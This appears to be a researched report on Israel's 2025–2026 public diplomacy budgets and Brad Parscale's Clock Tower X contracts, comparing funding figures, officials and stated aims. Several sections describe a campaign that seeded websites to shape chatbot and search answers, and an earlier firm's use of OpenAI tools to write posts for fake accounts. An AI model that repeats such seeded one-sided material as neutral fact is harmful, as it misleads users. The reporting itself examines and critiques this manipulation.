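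JTA's article on the 2026 budget ran in two Israeli newspapers with different multiples. The Times of Israel had "quintupled" in the headline and "nearly five times" in the text, while The Jerusalem Post's version of the same sentence had "more than four times". Both can be defended, since the multiple is 4.3 in shekels (2,350 divided by 545) and 4.9 in dollars (730 divided by 150).

The exchange rate accounts for the gap. The 2025 conversion implies about 3.63 shekels to the dollar and the 2026 conversion about 3.22, so each shekel bought more dollars in 2026. At the later rate, the 2025 budget would have been worth $169 million, and the dollar multiple would fall to 4.3, the same as the shekel multiple. The shekel figure is the better measure of what the Israeli government decided, because it budgets in shekels. But American contractors and advertising platforms charge in dollars, so the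 budget's power to buy their services grew almost fivefold.

In September 2025 the government added NIS 150 million to that year's budget, according to a Haaretz report that the Quincy Institute cites. This raised the 2025 total from NIS 545 million to NIS 695 million. The 2026 budget was only 3.4 times that total, which gives a third possible multiple. The addition explains why the institute puts the 2025 budget above $190 million when most outlets say $150 million. It also fits a ministry official's remark that December about a 30% increase, since 150 is 28% of 545.

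The Times of Israel and The Jerusalem Post both noted that the 2025 money came on top of what the ministry already received for such work. If the 2026 figure includes that ordinary funding, any multiple calculated from the two figures exaggerates the growth.

Eichner wrote that after the original NIS 545 million, Sa'ar secured "an additional 2 billion shekels" for 2026-2027. Spread evenly over two years, that would be NIS 1 billion a year, less than double the original budget and less than half of what other outlets reported for 2026 alone. The number makes more sense as an approximation of the 2026 budget. Eichner may have rounded up the NIS 1.8 billion increase from 2025 to 2026, which would fit the word "additional", or rounded down the 2026 total of NIS 2.35 billion. Neither possibility explains the mention of 2027. NIS 2.35 billion is the safer figure for 2026, and there is no firm figure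 for 2027.

Parscale's contracts total $45 million, some of which belonged to 2025. That total is about 6% of the $730 million. The June agreement alone, which falls entirely within 2026, is 4.3%. The texts and chatbot websites are therefore a small part of Israel's hasbara budget.

The New Arab may have made a similar mistake in December 2025, when it repeated Israeli reports of a $145 million campaign to manipulate chatbots. That is nearly the entire original allocation for 2025, which also had to cover ads and hundreds of visiting delegations, so the figure probably refers to the whole budget rather than a single project.

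### The Quincy Institute's $1 billion and its ranking

The largest figure in the coverage, more than $1 billion since October 2023, comes from the Quincy Institute. Its study describes this money as "direct expenditures" in the summary, but elsewhere as money Israel "has allocated". The second description is more accurate, because most of the total comes from budgets, with $750 million in the 2026 budget and at least $190 million in the 2025 budget. Smaller additions from 2023 and 2024, such as an emergency grant of 100 million shekels ($26 million), bring the sum close to $1 billion.

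The study's latest interviews date from June 2026, halfway through that year's budget period, so Israel could not have spent the full budget by then. The true commitment may be higher than the institute's estimate, because the institute identified at least eight other ministries that help to coordinate hasbara. The evidence supports the claim that Israel has committed about $1 billion worldwide much better than the claim that it has spent $1 billion on Americans.

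The institute's own figure for the United States is far lower, at more than $100 million reported under FARA since 2023. Even this covers more than publicity, because it includes Israeli clients of all kinds, such as the spyware company NSO Group, which spent $7.1 million on lobbying between 2023 and 2025. The largest spenders also include the Jewish Agency, which encourages Jewish immigration to Israel, and the World Zionist Organization, most of whose money goes on everyday operations. FARA figures leave out AIPAC, the American pro-Israel lobby, because American donors fund it.

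The institute also forecast that Israel would be the biggest spender under FARA in 2026, with its total more than tripling from 2024. Over the past ten years, though, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have each spent more than Israel, by the institute's account. The forecast is plausible, since the June contract alone adds $4.5 million a month, but it depends on Israel paying what it has promised.

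Ynet and The Jerusalem Post both kept the qualification that the ranking covers only money disclosed to the US government. The Post narrowed the ranking to spending on "influencing US public opinion", although FARA filings also include legal work and the lobbying of officials.

### Another $50 million

In a separate campaign in 2025, Israel bought about $50 million of international advertising on Google, YouTube, X and Outbrain, a company that places sponsored links on news sites. JTA listed the purchase among the uses of the 2025 budget, in the article that The Times of Israel and The Jerusalem Post both carried. DW, the German broadcaster, found a government document showing at least €42 million, or about $49 million, for ads on platforms such as YouTube and X since mid-June 2025. The ads targeted audiences in parts of Europe and North America.

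The Quincy Institute puts what appears to be the same purchase at around $45 million, and names Google, Meta and X as the platforms. Both of the Journal's main figures, $45 million and $50 million, therefore also appear in accounts of the earlier campaign. The surest way to tell the two apart is by who received the money. The 2025 money went to the advertising platforms, for ads that ran from June to December. The money in the Journal report went to American firms registered as Israel's agents, mostly under agreements that ran into 2026. X appears in both because Targeted Communications spent nearly $2 million of its Israeli money on ads there.

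The advertising purchase was also bigger than Parscale's first contract in 2025. The purchase and about $40 million for foreign delegations together took up about 60% of the original $150 million, while Parscale's contract took up 4%.

### The sums compared

In the table, "US" means work aimed at Americans and "worldwide" means that the money was not reserved for one country.

| Sum | Kind of figure | Period | Scope | Source |
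|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6m, at $1.5m a month | Contract value, Clock Tower X | September–December 2025 | US | Shaw |
| $9m | Contract value, Clock Tower X | Agreement filed 26 December 2025 | US | Poulson |
| Over $15m | Money paid to Clock Tower X | September 2025 to about March 2026 | US | Responsible Statecraft |
| $13m (part of the $15m) | Money spent by Clock Tower X | Same period | US | Responsible Statecraft |
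| $6.5m (part of the $13m) | Money paid to Sparkfire | To mid-May 2026 at the latest | US | Ynet |
| $31.5m, at $4.5m a month | Contract value, Clock Tower X | April–October 2026 | US | U.S. Department of Justice |
| $46.5m, or "more than $45m" | Money paid plus contract value | September 2025–October 2026 | US | Quincy Institute |
| $3.2m | Contract value, Show Faith by Works | From September 2025 | US | Quincy Institute |
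| $9.9m | Money paid to Targeted Communications | Contract from March 2025 | US | Responsible Statecraft |
| $900,000 | Contract value, Daniel Rosenberg | 2026 | US | Responsible Statecraft |
| Up to $900,000 | Contract value, Bridges Partners | To November 2025 | US | Quincy Institute |
| $161,500 | Money paid to Yoav Davis | From January 2024 or earlier | US | Quincy Institute |
| $150,000 of $600,000 | Money paid, and contract value, SKDK | April–September 2025 | US | Responsible Statecraft |
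| About $50m | Mostly contract value | Year to July 2026 | US | The Journal report |
| About $50m | Advertising purchase from the 2025 budget | June–December 2025 | International | The Times of Israel |
| About $40m | Money spent on delegations | 2025 | Visitors from many countries | The Times of Israel |
| NIS 545m ($150m) | Budget allocation | 2025 | Worldwide | The Times of Israel |
| NIS 150m (about $45m) | Addition to the 2025 allocation | From September 2025 | Worldwide | Quincy Institute |
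| NIS 2.35bn ($730m) | Budget allocation | 2026 | Worldwide | The New Arab |
| "Additional" NIS 2bn | Budget allocation, loosely stated | 2026–2027 | Worldwide | Eichner |
| Over $100m | Money spent under FARA | Since 2023 | US | Quincy Institute |
| Over $1bn | Mostly budget allocation | Since October 2023 | Worldwide | Quincy Institute |

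## Establishing which ministry and officials were responsible

FARA filings show where Israel's money goes after it reaches an American company, but they show little about who in the Israeli government decided to spend it. The main Israeli reporting on that question is Eichner's Ynet article of 17 July, which first covered Time's findings on Parscale and then discussed the Foreign Ministry.

### What officials told Ynet

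According to unnamed senior Foreign Ministry officials cited by Eichner, a significant portion of the hasbara money did not pass through the ministry's "professional mechanisms", presumably the career staff and departments that would normally plan and approve such spending. Eden Bar Tal, the ministry's director general, and Eran Shayovich took over the main responsibility for managing the budgets. Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar had brought in Shayovich, whom Eichner called an external adviser. The caption under Bar Tal's photograph says only that some of the money went through him.

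The officials were describing control of the money moving up, from the departments to the director general and the minister's own appointee. A director general is the highest-ranking official in an Israeli ministry, so money that Bar Tal managed was still under the ministry's control. The officials may not have been the source for the two names, since Eichner attributes to them only the sentence about the professional mechanisms.

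Other evidence partly supports the claim. The Quincy Institute found a ministry contract from September 2025 that paid $700,000 to Eagles' Wings, a New York-based evangelical organisation, for music festivals, advocacy events and influencers' trips to Israel. An Israeli official wrote in the contract that the project was very important to the ministry and to "the Office of the Director General in particular". Bar Tal's office evidently took a close interest in at least one American project, but the contract has no connection with Parscale and doesn't show whether career staff had a say in the project.

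Sa'ar and the career staff had also been at odds from the start. Jewish Insider's *Israel’s foreign minister is looking for a way to spend $150 million* described a meeting in December 2024 at which Sa'ar repeatedly asked David Saranga, the ministry's director of digital diplomacy, why his staff were not doing what the outside guests suggested. One participant left convinced that Sa'ar wanted to shake up the ministry. A minister that dissatisfied with his staff might well have kept the new money from them. But staff who had lost control of a record budget also had a reason to complain to a reporter, especially in a week when Parscale's work was embarrassing the government.

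Eichner describes Shayovich as an external adviser, but the Quincy Institute calls him the ministry's chief of staff and the leader of Project 545, the hasbara programme named after its original budget of NIS 545 million. Before that, he worked in the Prime Minister's Office on matters arising from the 7 October attack. Both descriptions could be fair, because Israeli ministers choose their own chiefs of staff, so a career diplomat could easily see one as an outsider.

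Shayovich's own posts, not just anonymous sources, support the claim that he led the project. He wrote on Facebook that his team had spent six weeks building the programme and another seven testing its parts. In December 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that successful pilots had led to the 30% increase in "our budget".

### How Sa'ar got the budget

Sa'ar obtained the money through coalition bargaining in November 2024, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu needed to strengthen his majority. According to a JTA article in The Jerusalem Post, Sa'ar's New Hope party agreed to rejoin the coalition in return for the hasbara funding and his appointment as foreign minister. The Israeli site Passport News reported that the agreement with Netanyahu's Likud party made Sa'ar responsible for public diplomacy abroad, and that the government approved the extra money unanimously.

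The same article reported that Sa'ar had told Bar Tal a week earlier to prepare a strategy and an action plan. Bar Tal had become director general on 17 November 2024, a week after Sa'ar arrived, according to the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Director-General exchange ceremony held at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*. The director general's leading role was therefore public from the beginning, and Eichner's sources were partly objecting to an arrangement Sa'ar had announced.

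The ministry had money before it had a plan for spending it. Jewish Insider found that Sa'ar was still collecting ideas in December 2024 from former army spokesmen, think-tank fellows, a model, a comedian and a make-up influencer. The following June, *Can Israel win the narrative war?* (Avitan Cohen, 2025), a feature in the daily Israel Hayom, reported that the ministry had not fully used its budget. Clock Tower X's first contract came about three months later.

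In December 2025 the government approved a public diplomacy directorate inside the Foreign Ministry as a central unit for this work. Ynet reported that Naor Gilon would run it and bring in specialists in digital media, marketing and advertising. Gilon had been ambassador to India, Italy and the Netherlands and had also served in Washington. Clock Tower X had already been working for Israel for three months by then, so Gilon's directorate cannot have chosen Parscale.

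The ministry already had a public diplomacy division. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 54 מישיבת ועדת המשנה למדיניות חוץ והסברה* (2025) (minutes of the subcommittee on foreign policy and hasbara) lists Yaakov Livne, the ministry's deputy director general for public diplomacy, among the attendees at a March 2025 hearing. If Bar Tal and Shayovich bypassed anyone in 2025, it was probably Livne's division. Gilon was in his post when Clock Tower X signed its larger agreement in June 2026, but whether he played any part in it is unknown.

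On 12 July 2026, five days before Eichner's article, Bar Tal told a Knesset committee that the Foreign Ministry administers the main public diplomacy budget, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s 'hasbara' overhaul raises questions over coordination, leadership*. He put that budget at about NIS 1.2 billion, roughly half the NIS 2.35 billion announced for 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Smotrich, Sa'ar approve NIS 2.35 billion in hasbara budget* reported that the government had so far authorised NIS 1 billion when the finance minister and Sa'ar approved the larger sum, which may explain the gap. Bar Tal's figure also makes Eichner's NIS 2 billion for two years more plausible.

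### What the American filings establish

The contractors' filings are good evidence of who hired each firm, but many do not name a ministry. Clock Tower X's *Exhibit AB* (2026), from June, names "HAVAS Media Network" as the firm's foreign client and confirms a formal written contract. The U.S. Department of Justice lists the same client as "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH".

Havas's name alone does not show that the Foreign Ministry was the client, because Havas also works for other parts of the Israeli government. According to a Haaretz count cited by the Quincy Institute, Havas has received more than $100 million from Israel since 2018, at first mainly to promote tourism. In a supplemental statement of 30 June 2026, another American contractor named its client as the Ministry of Tourism, through Havas's US company and the Government Advertising Agency (known by its Hebrew acronym,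 LAPAM). LAPAM buys publicity for ministries across the government, so readers can't tell from "Israel via Havas" alone which ministry paid.

Two other filings connect the work to the Foreign Ministry through Havas. Porath cites one from September 2025, which states that Havas hired Parscale's Clock Tower X as a subcontractor under its agreement with the ministry. The other concerns Piro, a New York media company linked to the fake research institute that Wullman wrote about. The Jerusalem Post reported in August that Piro had filed a $100,000 work order, dated 20 July, for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative". The order came through Havas's German arm and the advertising agency, and the work was for the Foreign Ministry.

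A Havas employee told the Quincy Institute anonymously that Israel needed an intermediary with a large network of creative agencies and media contacts. That is a plausible commercial reason, and Shaw found that the three American firms that took on Israeli work in autumn 2025 were all newly formed and all worked through Havas. But Israel did not always use an intermediary. In *Entirely Unaware*, feralamerica, a blogger who monitors the FARA register, found that Sniper Advertising Services had registered in June 2026 and named Gideon Sa'ar. This may not mean that Sa'ar dealt with the company himself, because the FARA form asks anyone who works for a foreign government to name the official they deal with, and a minister's name can stand for the whole ministry. A data company whose products Sniper resells told the blogger that no campaigns were active.

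Particle News' *Brad Parscale Registers as Foreign Agent for Israel* reports that the same part of the form in Parscale's September 2025 paperwork lists the foreign minister's office and Shayovich as contacts. If so, a public document links Shayovich, one of the two men in Eichner's article, to the largest American contract. However, Particle News summarises other outlets' reports, so its account needs checking against the filing.

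| Link in the chain | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition agreement makes Sa'ar responsible for hasbara abroad | On the record | Passport News |
| Sa'ar tells Bar Tal to prepare the plan | On the record | Passport News |
| Shayovich leads Project 545 | On the record, in his own posts | Quincy Institute |
| Foreign Ministry administers the main budget | On the record, from Bar Tal | The Jerusalem Post |
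| Much of the money bypasses the career staff | Anonymous officials | Eichner |
| Havas works under an agreement with the Foreign Ministry | Filing | Porath |
| Havas hires Clock Tower X | Filing | Clock Tower X |
| Shayovich is a contact for Clock Tower X's contract | Second-hand account of a filing | Particle News |
| Clock Tower X pays Sparkfire and others | Filing | The Intercept |

There is strong evidence that the Foreign Ministry was responsible, and Sa'ar is politically accountable for its actions. The evidence about individual officials is weaker. Bar Tal and Shayovich held senior roles in the programme that paid for Parscale's work, but none of this evidence shows who approved his hiring.

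### The "eight other ministries"

The Quincy Institute writes that the Foreign Ministry leads most official hasbara and that "at least eight other ministries" help to coordinate it. That number looks wrong. The institute cites an April 2024 press release from the Prime Minister's Office and an article by the investigative site Shomrim. Elsewhere, the study takes from that press release a list of eight bodies, including the Foreign Ministry. Only three of the other seven are ministries (Diaspora Affairs, Public Diplomacy and Strategic Affairs). The rest are the army, the police, the Government Press Office and the Government Advertising Agency. Unless the Shomrim article adds others, "seven other government bodies" would be more accurate.

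Several of these bodies have run their own projects. Until December 2024, the army spokesman's unit ran a supposed news service called Fact Check on WhatsApp, YouTube and Instagram without revealing its connection to the army. In September 2024, the Prime Minister's Office hired eight English-speaking spokespeople without a tender. Another campaign, Voices of Israel, moved from Strategic Affairs to the Foreign Ministry and then to Diaspora Affairs within ten years.

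Ministries also share projects. Sa'ar's office said in 2024 that his new programme would run alongside similar work by the Diaspora Affairs Ministry. The diaspora minister, Amichai Chikli, later met a group of young conservative American influencers whose trip the Foreign Ministry had funded. Neither example shows that another ministry helped pay for Parscale's texts or websites.

### The Diaspora Affairs Ministry's campaign of 2024

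An earlier scandal involving Chikli's ministry is easy to confuse with the 2026 campaign. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that the ministry was paying Stoic, an Israeli political consulting firm, $2 million to keep Democratic members of Congress supportive of Israel during the Gaza war. The same day, FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks disinformation, reported that it had traced five websites to Stoic. The sites were aimed mostly at younger progressive Americans. One rated American universities as safe or unsafe for Jewish students, and another argued against a Palestinian state.

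The technical evidence of Stoic's involvement was fairly good. Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza*, an NPR report, said that the sites shared an internet address and that their public source code mentioned Stoic's web domain and a user whose name resembled a co-founder's. Meta and OpenAI had already removed fake accounts that they connected to the firm. OpenAI said Stoic had used its tools to write articles and comments, which the accounts then posted. The claim that the Diaspora Affairs Ministry paid for the work comes instead from the New York Times.

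Chikli denied the allegation and accused FakeReporter of "slander against IDF soldiers and the State of Israel". Stoic did not answer NPR's interview requests. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, responded to the report by calling for an Israeli investigation.

That August the Israeli media-criticism site The Seventh Eye published an investigation of Chikli's ministry, under a headline saying the ministry should have won the hasbara war for Israel but had lost it. According to the investigation, the ministry had put tens of millions of shekels into non-governmental ventures, some with a political slant, meant to spread covert propaganda for the government. Nearly everyone involved, including hasbara activists from Likud, agreed that something had gone wrong.

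The 2024 and 2026 campaigns both used AI and websites that gave little sign of who was behind them, but otherwise differed in most ways. Chikli's ministry allegedly paid an Israeli firm to reach Democrats through accounts that pretended to belong to ordinary people, whereas Sa'ar's Foreign Ministry used registered American agents and aimed mainly at conservatives and Christians. The Foreign Ministry has done undisclosed work before, though. In 2009 one of its officials told an Israeli newspaper that it was hiring people to post in foreign languages and that they would not have to disclose their employer.

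### The argument over coordination

Israelis argued over who should run hasbara long before Parscale's contract. Galit Distel Atbaryan, the public diplomacy minister, resigned days after the 7 October attack, saying she could not justify the duplication of powers. Yaakov Katz of the Jewish People Policy Institute, an Israeli think tank, complained of "too many cooks in the kitchen".

The National Public Diplomacy Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office should have settled such disputes, but it was weak for most of the period. Avitan Cohen described it in June 2025 as badly understaffed and without a leader for over a year. It got one only after the 2026 budget had been announced. Ynet's *Tzipi Hotovely Appointed Head of National Public Diplomacy in PM's Office* reported that Hotovely, a former ambassador to the United Kingdom, was to start on 5 May 2026. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Noam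 Shapira appointed first Director of Public Diplomacy Staff since 2023* reported that the government had filled a second senior post without the usual tender, and that rival candidates reportedly thought the outcome had been fixed in advance. When Havas first hired Clock Tower X, the Foreign Ministry had money and a programme, but the directorate meant to coordinate it had no head.

Neville Teller returned to the subject in a Jerusalem Post opinion piece on 26 October 2026, describing the Knesset debate of 12 July. Hotovely had told the committee that she found "great difficulties" on arrival and was rebuilding the directorate. Teller pointed out that her directorate and the Foreign Ministry's own unit often have the same name in English. The directorate sets policy and coordinates the various bodies, but the Foreign Ministry holds the main budget and carries out the work through its embassies.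 Teller called this "coordination rather than command" and thought it could work in principle, but he worried about duplication and unclear accountability.

That diagnosis fits the Parscale contract, where the national coordinator and the ministry that held the money could each refer questions to the other. Teller's article is less convincing when it attributes the budget's growth "almost certainly" to Hotovely's appointment, because Sa'ar had secured the first large increase about sixteen months before she was appointed and the second about four months before.

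### The Knesset and the State Comptroller

A spring 2026 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post called for the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee to review the whole structure and consider an independent public diplomacy authority. It cited a "recent" State Comptroller report that counted more than 35 government bodies active abroad, often without coordination. The figure probably comes from the State Comptroller's *Israel's Foreign Affairs Framework and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Budget Crisis* (2020), whose Hebrew summary counts 35 such bodies in 2019. That count covers all kinds of foreign relations and predates both the Gaza war and the American contracts.

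The Comptroller audited the Foreign Ministry's hasbara work in 2016 and recorded that the ministry was responsible for presenting Israel's case and improving its image abroad. This seems inconsistent with Bar Tal's statement to the Knesset that public diplomacy had scarcely featured in the ministry's mission until the end of 2024. He may have been referring to resources, since he also said the ministry used to spend no more than NIS 27 million a year on it.

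Searches found no Comptroller's audit of Havas, Clock Tower X or the other American contracts, and no Knesset hearing devoted to them. The Knesset's hearings on hasbara dealt with broader subjects, such as the war effort in March 2025 and, at another session, falling support among young Americans. All Israel News' *Facing our enemies’ global information war, Israel needs far greater investment* describes Sa'ar arguing for more money before the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee. The 12 July debate took place a day or two before Time published its investigation, so members could not have asked about its findings.

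A closed hearing is possible, since the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee does much of its work in private, and the Comptroller may still conduct an audit. The Knesset can be slow to take up such audits. When its State Control Committee met in January 2025 to discuss the struggle against boycotts and antisemitism abroad, the report on the agenda was from the Comptroller's 2016 series, according to the committee's minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 180 מישיבת הוועדה לענייני ביקורת המדינה* (2025).

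## Comparing the official aims with the reported ones

Clock Tower X's contracts give one purpose, combating antisemitism in the United States. Parscale and Israeli officials have told reporters about several others. Some American officials suspect that the campaign tried to weaken support for President Trump's agreement with Iran, but Parscale denies this.

### Countering antisemitism online

The official aim comes from the firm's FARA filings. The Washington Examiner found it in the first ones, from September 2025, and the firm repeated it almost unchanged in June 2026. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) described the job in the same terms, while Sludge (2025) put "antisemitism" in quotation marks. In July, Parscale told the Examiner he had begun the effort three years earlier because he "saw a rise in Jewish hatred". That would be about two years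 before Israel hired him.

Some of the firm's output fits this aim. In February 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an article on where criticism of Israeli policy ends and antisemitism begins. The article recommended the working definition of antisemitism from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, and argued that this definition protects political criticism. Eyal Yakoby, an influencer whom Time magazine named in its investigation of the campaign, also said he was paid to combat antisemitism online.

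Much of the rest has little to do with antisemitism. The Washington Examiner described 11 of the firm's websites, none of them mainly about antisemitism. Their subjects include trade, technology, culture, law, the US–Israel alliance and Iran. In a May 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) included articles that praised Israel's use of AI in the war against Iran and linked anti-Israel activists to protests against American data centres. Another article, Clock Tower X's *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026), criticised the Palestinian Authority's payments to prisoners.

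If hatred of Israel spills over into hatred of Jews, anything that improves Israel's reputation may help, but that reasoning would make the contract's stated purpose broad enough to cover almost any publicity for Israel. According to the Examiner, Israel was also to judge the firm partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reached, which is a measure of opinion and suggests a wider aim than the stated one.

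### Keeping young conservatives on Israel's side

An unnamed Foreign Ministry official told Time that the campaign was also meant to stop young conservatives from turning against Israel. Parscale, on the other side of the contract, acknowledged to Time that keeping young conservatives' support was one goal, Ynetnews reported. Time's article, by Eric Cortellessa, was titled "Trump's Ex-Campaign Manager Is Running An Israeli Influence Operation Targeting the MAGA Base", according to *The Truth About Foreign Influence Campaigns in America on Social Media* (2026), a page on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website. MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is the movement of Trump's most committed supporters.

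The first contract only partly supports this aim, since the clause on young audiences that Responsible Statecraft quoted doesn't mention politics. The promise to place messages at Salem Media and the choice of Parscale point to the conservative part of the aim.

The Jerusalem Post's summary of 19 July presented Parscale's claim about himself as the Foreign Ministry's own view. The ministry official had said, in Time's words as quoted by Common Dreams, that Parscale "presented himself as uniquely positioned" to improve Israel's reputation among young conservatives. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the ministry believed he was uniquely capable of doing so.

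Israeli readers could have learned of this aim eight months before Time's article. *AI hasbara*, published on 6 November 2025 in the left-leaning Israeli daily Haaretz, connected the new American contracts with a sharp drop in support on the conservative right.

Three people familiar with the campaign told Time that conservative influencers received suggested wording in private group chats and were paid according to how many people saw and reacted to their posts. Parscale told the Journal that he had not hired influencers for Israel. Both accounts could be literally true, because Time's sources described a network of firms that Parscale oversaw, owned or had created, and one of those firms could have done the hiring. Yakoby called his own arrangement "more like a collaboration" and said that nobody had paid him to promote views he didn't already hold.

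### Making chatbots more favourable

The aim of influencing chatbots is the best documented. The first contract required "GPT framing results", and Parscale confirmed to the Examiner in March 2026 that he was using the websites to influence search engines and chatbots.

Parscale and his critics disagree over what to call this work. According to Axios, Parscale thought that AI platforms drew mostly on anti-Israel material, so he saw the websites as correcting an imbalance. He told the Examiner that getting accurate information into AI systems was "ethical and critical". Craig Holman of Public Citizen, an American watchdog group, replied that he had never heard of any lobbying interest, foreign or domestic, manipulating search results. In October, a follow-up by YAC News still used the word "manipulate" in its headline, *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to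 manipulate* (2026).

Parscale's defence depends on the material being accurate, and an article about hunger in Gaza on his site Factsignal is a poor example of accuracy. The article, which is in the May filing, argued that claims of famine had spread before the evidence supported them. Its title closely follows that of the first source it cites, an article by HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media-monitoring group. The other three footnotes cite an Israeli think tank, an Israeli government document and an American opinion site. The government document replies to the UN-backed body that classifies food crises, but the footnotes don't include that body's own findings. A chatbot that drew on this page would repeat one side's case in the style of a fact-check.

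### Learning what Americans worry about

Only Parscale has described the text messages as a way to learn Americans' concerns about Israel and report them to the Israeli government. The opening text that Responsible Statecraft published fits his description, since "John" wrote that the group was "gathering views on Israel today". Ynetnews' *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) reported that Parscale regularly returned to Israel to brief officials, so he could have passed on people's replies then.

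No journalist has published one of these reports, and Parscale's remark, as the Israeli outlets relayed it, doesn't make clear what officials received. It could describe a summary of common worries, which would be ordinary market research, or a file of individual replies with phone numbers, which would be much more sensitive, particularly because the people who wrote them thought they were talking to a peace group.

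The texts also had a purpose besides research, which The Jerusalem Post quoted from the Journal: "educating people about the importance of the US-Israel relationship". The senders' links to Clock Tower X's own websites and videos served that purpose.

### "Shaping consciousness"

The broadest aim comes from Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar. Ynetnews reported that he said "late last year" that Israel had set its 2026 hasbara budget to expand its efforts "to shape consciousness" and improve its image around the world. It did not report where he said this.

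The phrase sounds close to mind control in English, but the Hebrew word *toda'a* ("consciousness") is common in debates about hasbara and often means little more than public opinion. Ynetnews translated other parts of this article back from Hebrew, so it may have done the same here. The Jerusalem Post, describing the same budget, mentioned only improving Israel's image and global standing.

Sa'ar's aim applies to the whole worldwide budget, of which Parscale's June agreement was about 4%, so it reveals little about what any American contractor was told to do. It is also general enough to cover every other aim here, including combating antisemitism.

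### Haaretz on the websites' messages

In April 2026 Omer Benjakob, who covers disinformation for Haaretz, described the newspaper's analysis of Clock Tower X's websites. The analysis found that the sites addressed the evangelical right and carried messages about settlements, Palestinians and Islam. That would make the campaign more ideological than its contracts suggest, since many Israelis disagree about the settlements.

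Searches did not find the article Benjakob described. The nearest match is *AI hasbara*, the Haaretz investigation from November 2025, which reported on contracts to reach millions of churchgoers and on bot networks to amplify pro-Israel messages. The New Arab's summary, *Israel funds AI, church and VR propaganda campaigns to rebuild US support* (2025), published the next day, also focuses on the contracts and the ministries behind them. Benjakob may have been describing a later article.

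The firm's own filings support part of the finding. In December 2025, Clock Tower X (2025) filed a web text claiming that Christian life is stable where Israeli law applies, while Christians have steadily left the areas that Palestinian authorities govern. The text described the murder of a Christian bookseller, Rami Ayyad, and blamed continuing hostility on a lack of accountability, but added that not every Muslim neighbour takes part in or supports such attacks. Evangelicals are the obvious audience for the text, which concerns both Palestinians and Islam.

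There is less evidence on settlements. At one point the December text compares Palestinian areas with Israel's "internationally recognized borders", which leave the settlements out. The other filed articles discussed here are about different subjects. Several of the sites, such as Econora on trade and Innovascope on technology, also have no obvious religious audience. Haaretz's description therefore seems right for some sites in the network, but not all.

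### The agreement with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in late February 2026. On 17 June, Washington and Tehran reached a temporary ceasefire deal, set out in a memorandum of understanding. According to Time, a senior US official following the online reaction noticed that several MAGA influencers had posted nearly identical messages against the deal. The official reviewed the posts and concluded that they appeared coordinated.

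An intelligence official told Time that American influencers were taking a foreign country's money and then trying to change the president's view. Raw Story quoted Time as writing that Parscale's operation had "evolved into an influence campaign" that conflicted with Trump's political interests. A White House spokesperson declined to comment and said the White House was unaware of the campaign.

The group chats that Time described would explain why several influencers posted almost the same words. But in the passages that other outlets quoted, none of Time's sources said that the messages against the deal had come through those chats. Another organiser could have supplied the wording, or the influencers could have copied one another. The deal also faced plenty of genuine opposition. Reuters (2026) reported that critics in both countries faulted it for leaving Iran's missile programme alone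 and for offering no clear way to dismantle its nuclear facilities.

Parscale told Time that he had never "funded, organized, or participated in" any effort to undermine Trump, including over the ceasefire. He called it ridiculous to treat every pro-Israel voice as part of his campaign, and said paying such people for their views would be like paying the sun to rise. This fairly answers the charge that he created the opposition, but it doesn't explain the near-identical wording.

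The public record does show that his firm campaigned for the war. Shaw (2026), in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, reported that within days of the first strikes the firm's websites published claims that Iranians had celebrated them. Other articles linked anti-war protesters to Chinese Communist Party funding networks. On 22 April, 11 days after Vance arrived in Islamabad for talks with Iranian officials, the firm sent an email that praised "the full might of our military" and described Iran as a danger to be confronted directly.

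The email doesn't mention the talks, and it presents the war as "America First", one of Trump's slogans. In the spring, Parscale could reasonably say his material matched the administration's policy, as he had told the Examiner in March, but the June agreement changed that policy. A post or an instruction from after 17 June connecting his firms with attacks on the deal would prove Time's suspicion, but neither Vance nor Time, as other outlets quoted it, produced one.

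### Vance's accusation

On Joe Rogan's podcast on 15 July, Vance, who had until recently led the talks with Iran, described a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail the deal. He said that people who had received the money were attacking him dishonestly, including through social media posts and leaks to reporters.

Much of this came from Time. Vance told Rogan that a friend had sent him the article, and he cited it for the claim that Parscale had paid the people attacking him, so his statement shouldn't count as a second source for that claim. He also claimed some knowledge of his own. Jewish Insider's *Vance alleges Israeli influence campaigns ‘manipulating’ American opinion on Iran war* (2026) quoted him as saying that "we know beyond a shadow of a doubt" that people within Israel's system wanted the war to go on indefinitely. As vice president, he may well have seen intelligence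 about this, but he didn't describe any.

Vance's accusation combined the claim that influencers who took Israeli money attacked the deal with the claim that Israel paid them to attack it. The first could be true without the second if people who already opposed the deal were taking Israeli money for other posts. Vance also had a political interest in the second, stronger claim. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who criticises both Israel and the administration, told the Examiner that Vance was distancing himself from a bad policy to be viable in the 2028 election.

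Israeli outlets reported the same interview differently. The Jerusalem Post's *JD Vance says Israeli funded campaign attacked him over Iran deal* opened by reporting that Vance had "downplayed" Israel's influence on American policy, since he had said that such efforts were normal and that he would ignore them. Ynet's English report presented the interview as a continuation of his sharp criticism of Israel and began with his remarks about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's ties to Israeli intelligence.

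### How Ynet's headline changed the claim

Ynet's Hebrew headline of 14 July, the day before the podcast, reads in translation "Trump's campaign manager, whom Israel hired to change public opinion on the agreement with Iran". Israel hired Parscale in September 2025, about five months before the war and nine months before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have been the reason. The firm's second contract is dated 2 June 2026, 15 days before the deal, when talks were already under way, but its stated purpose was still to combat antisemitism.

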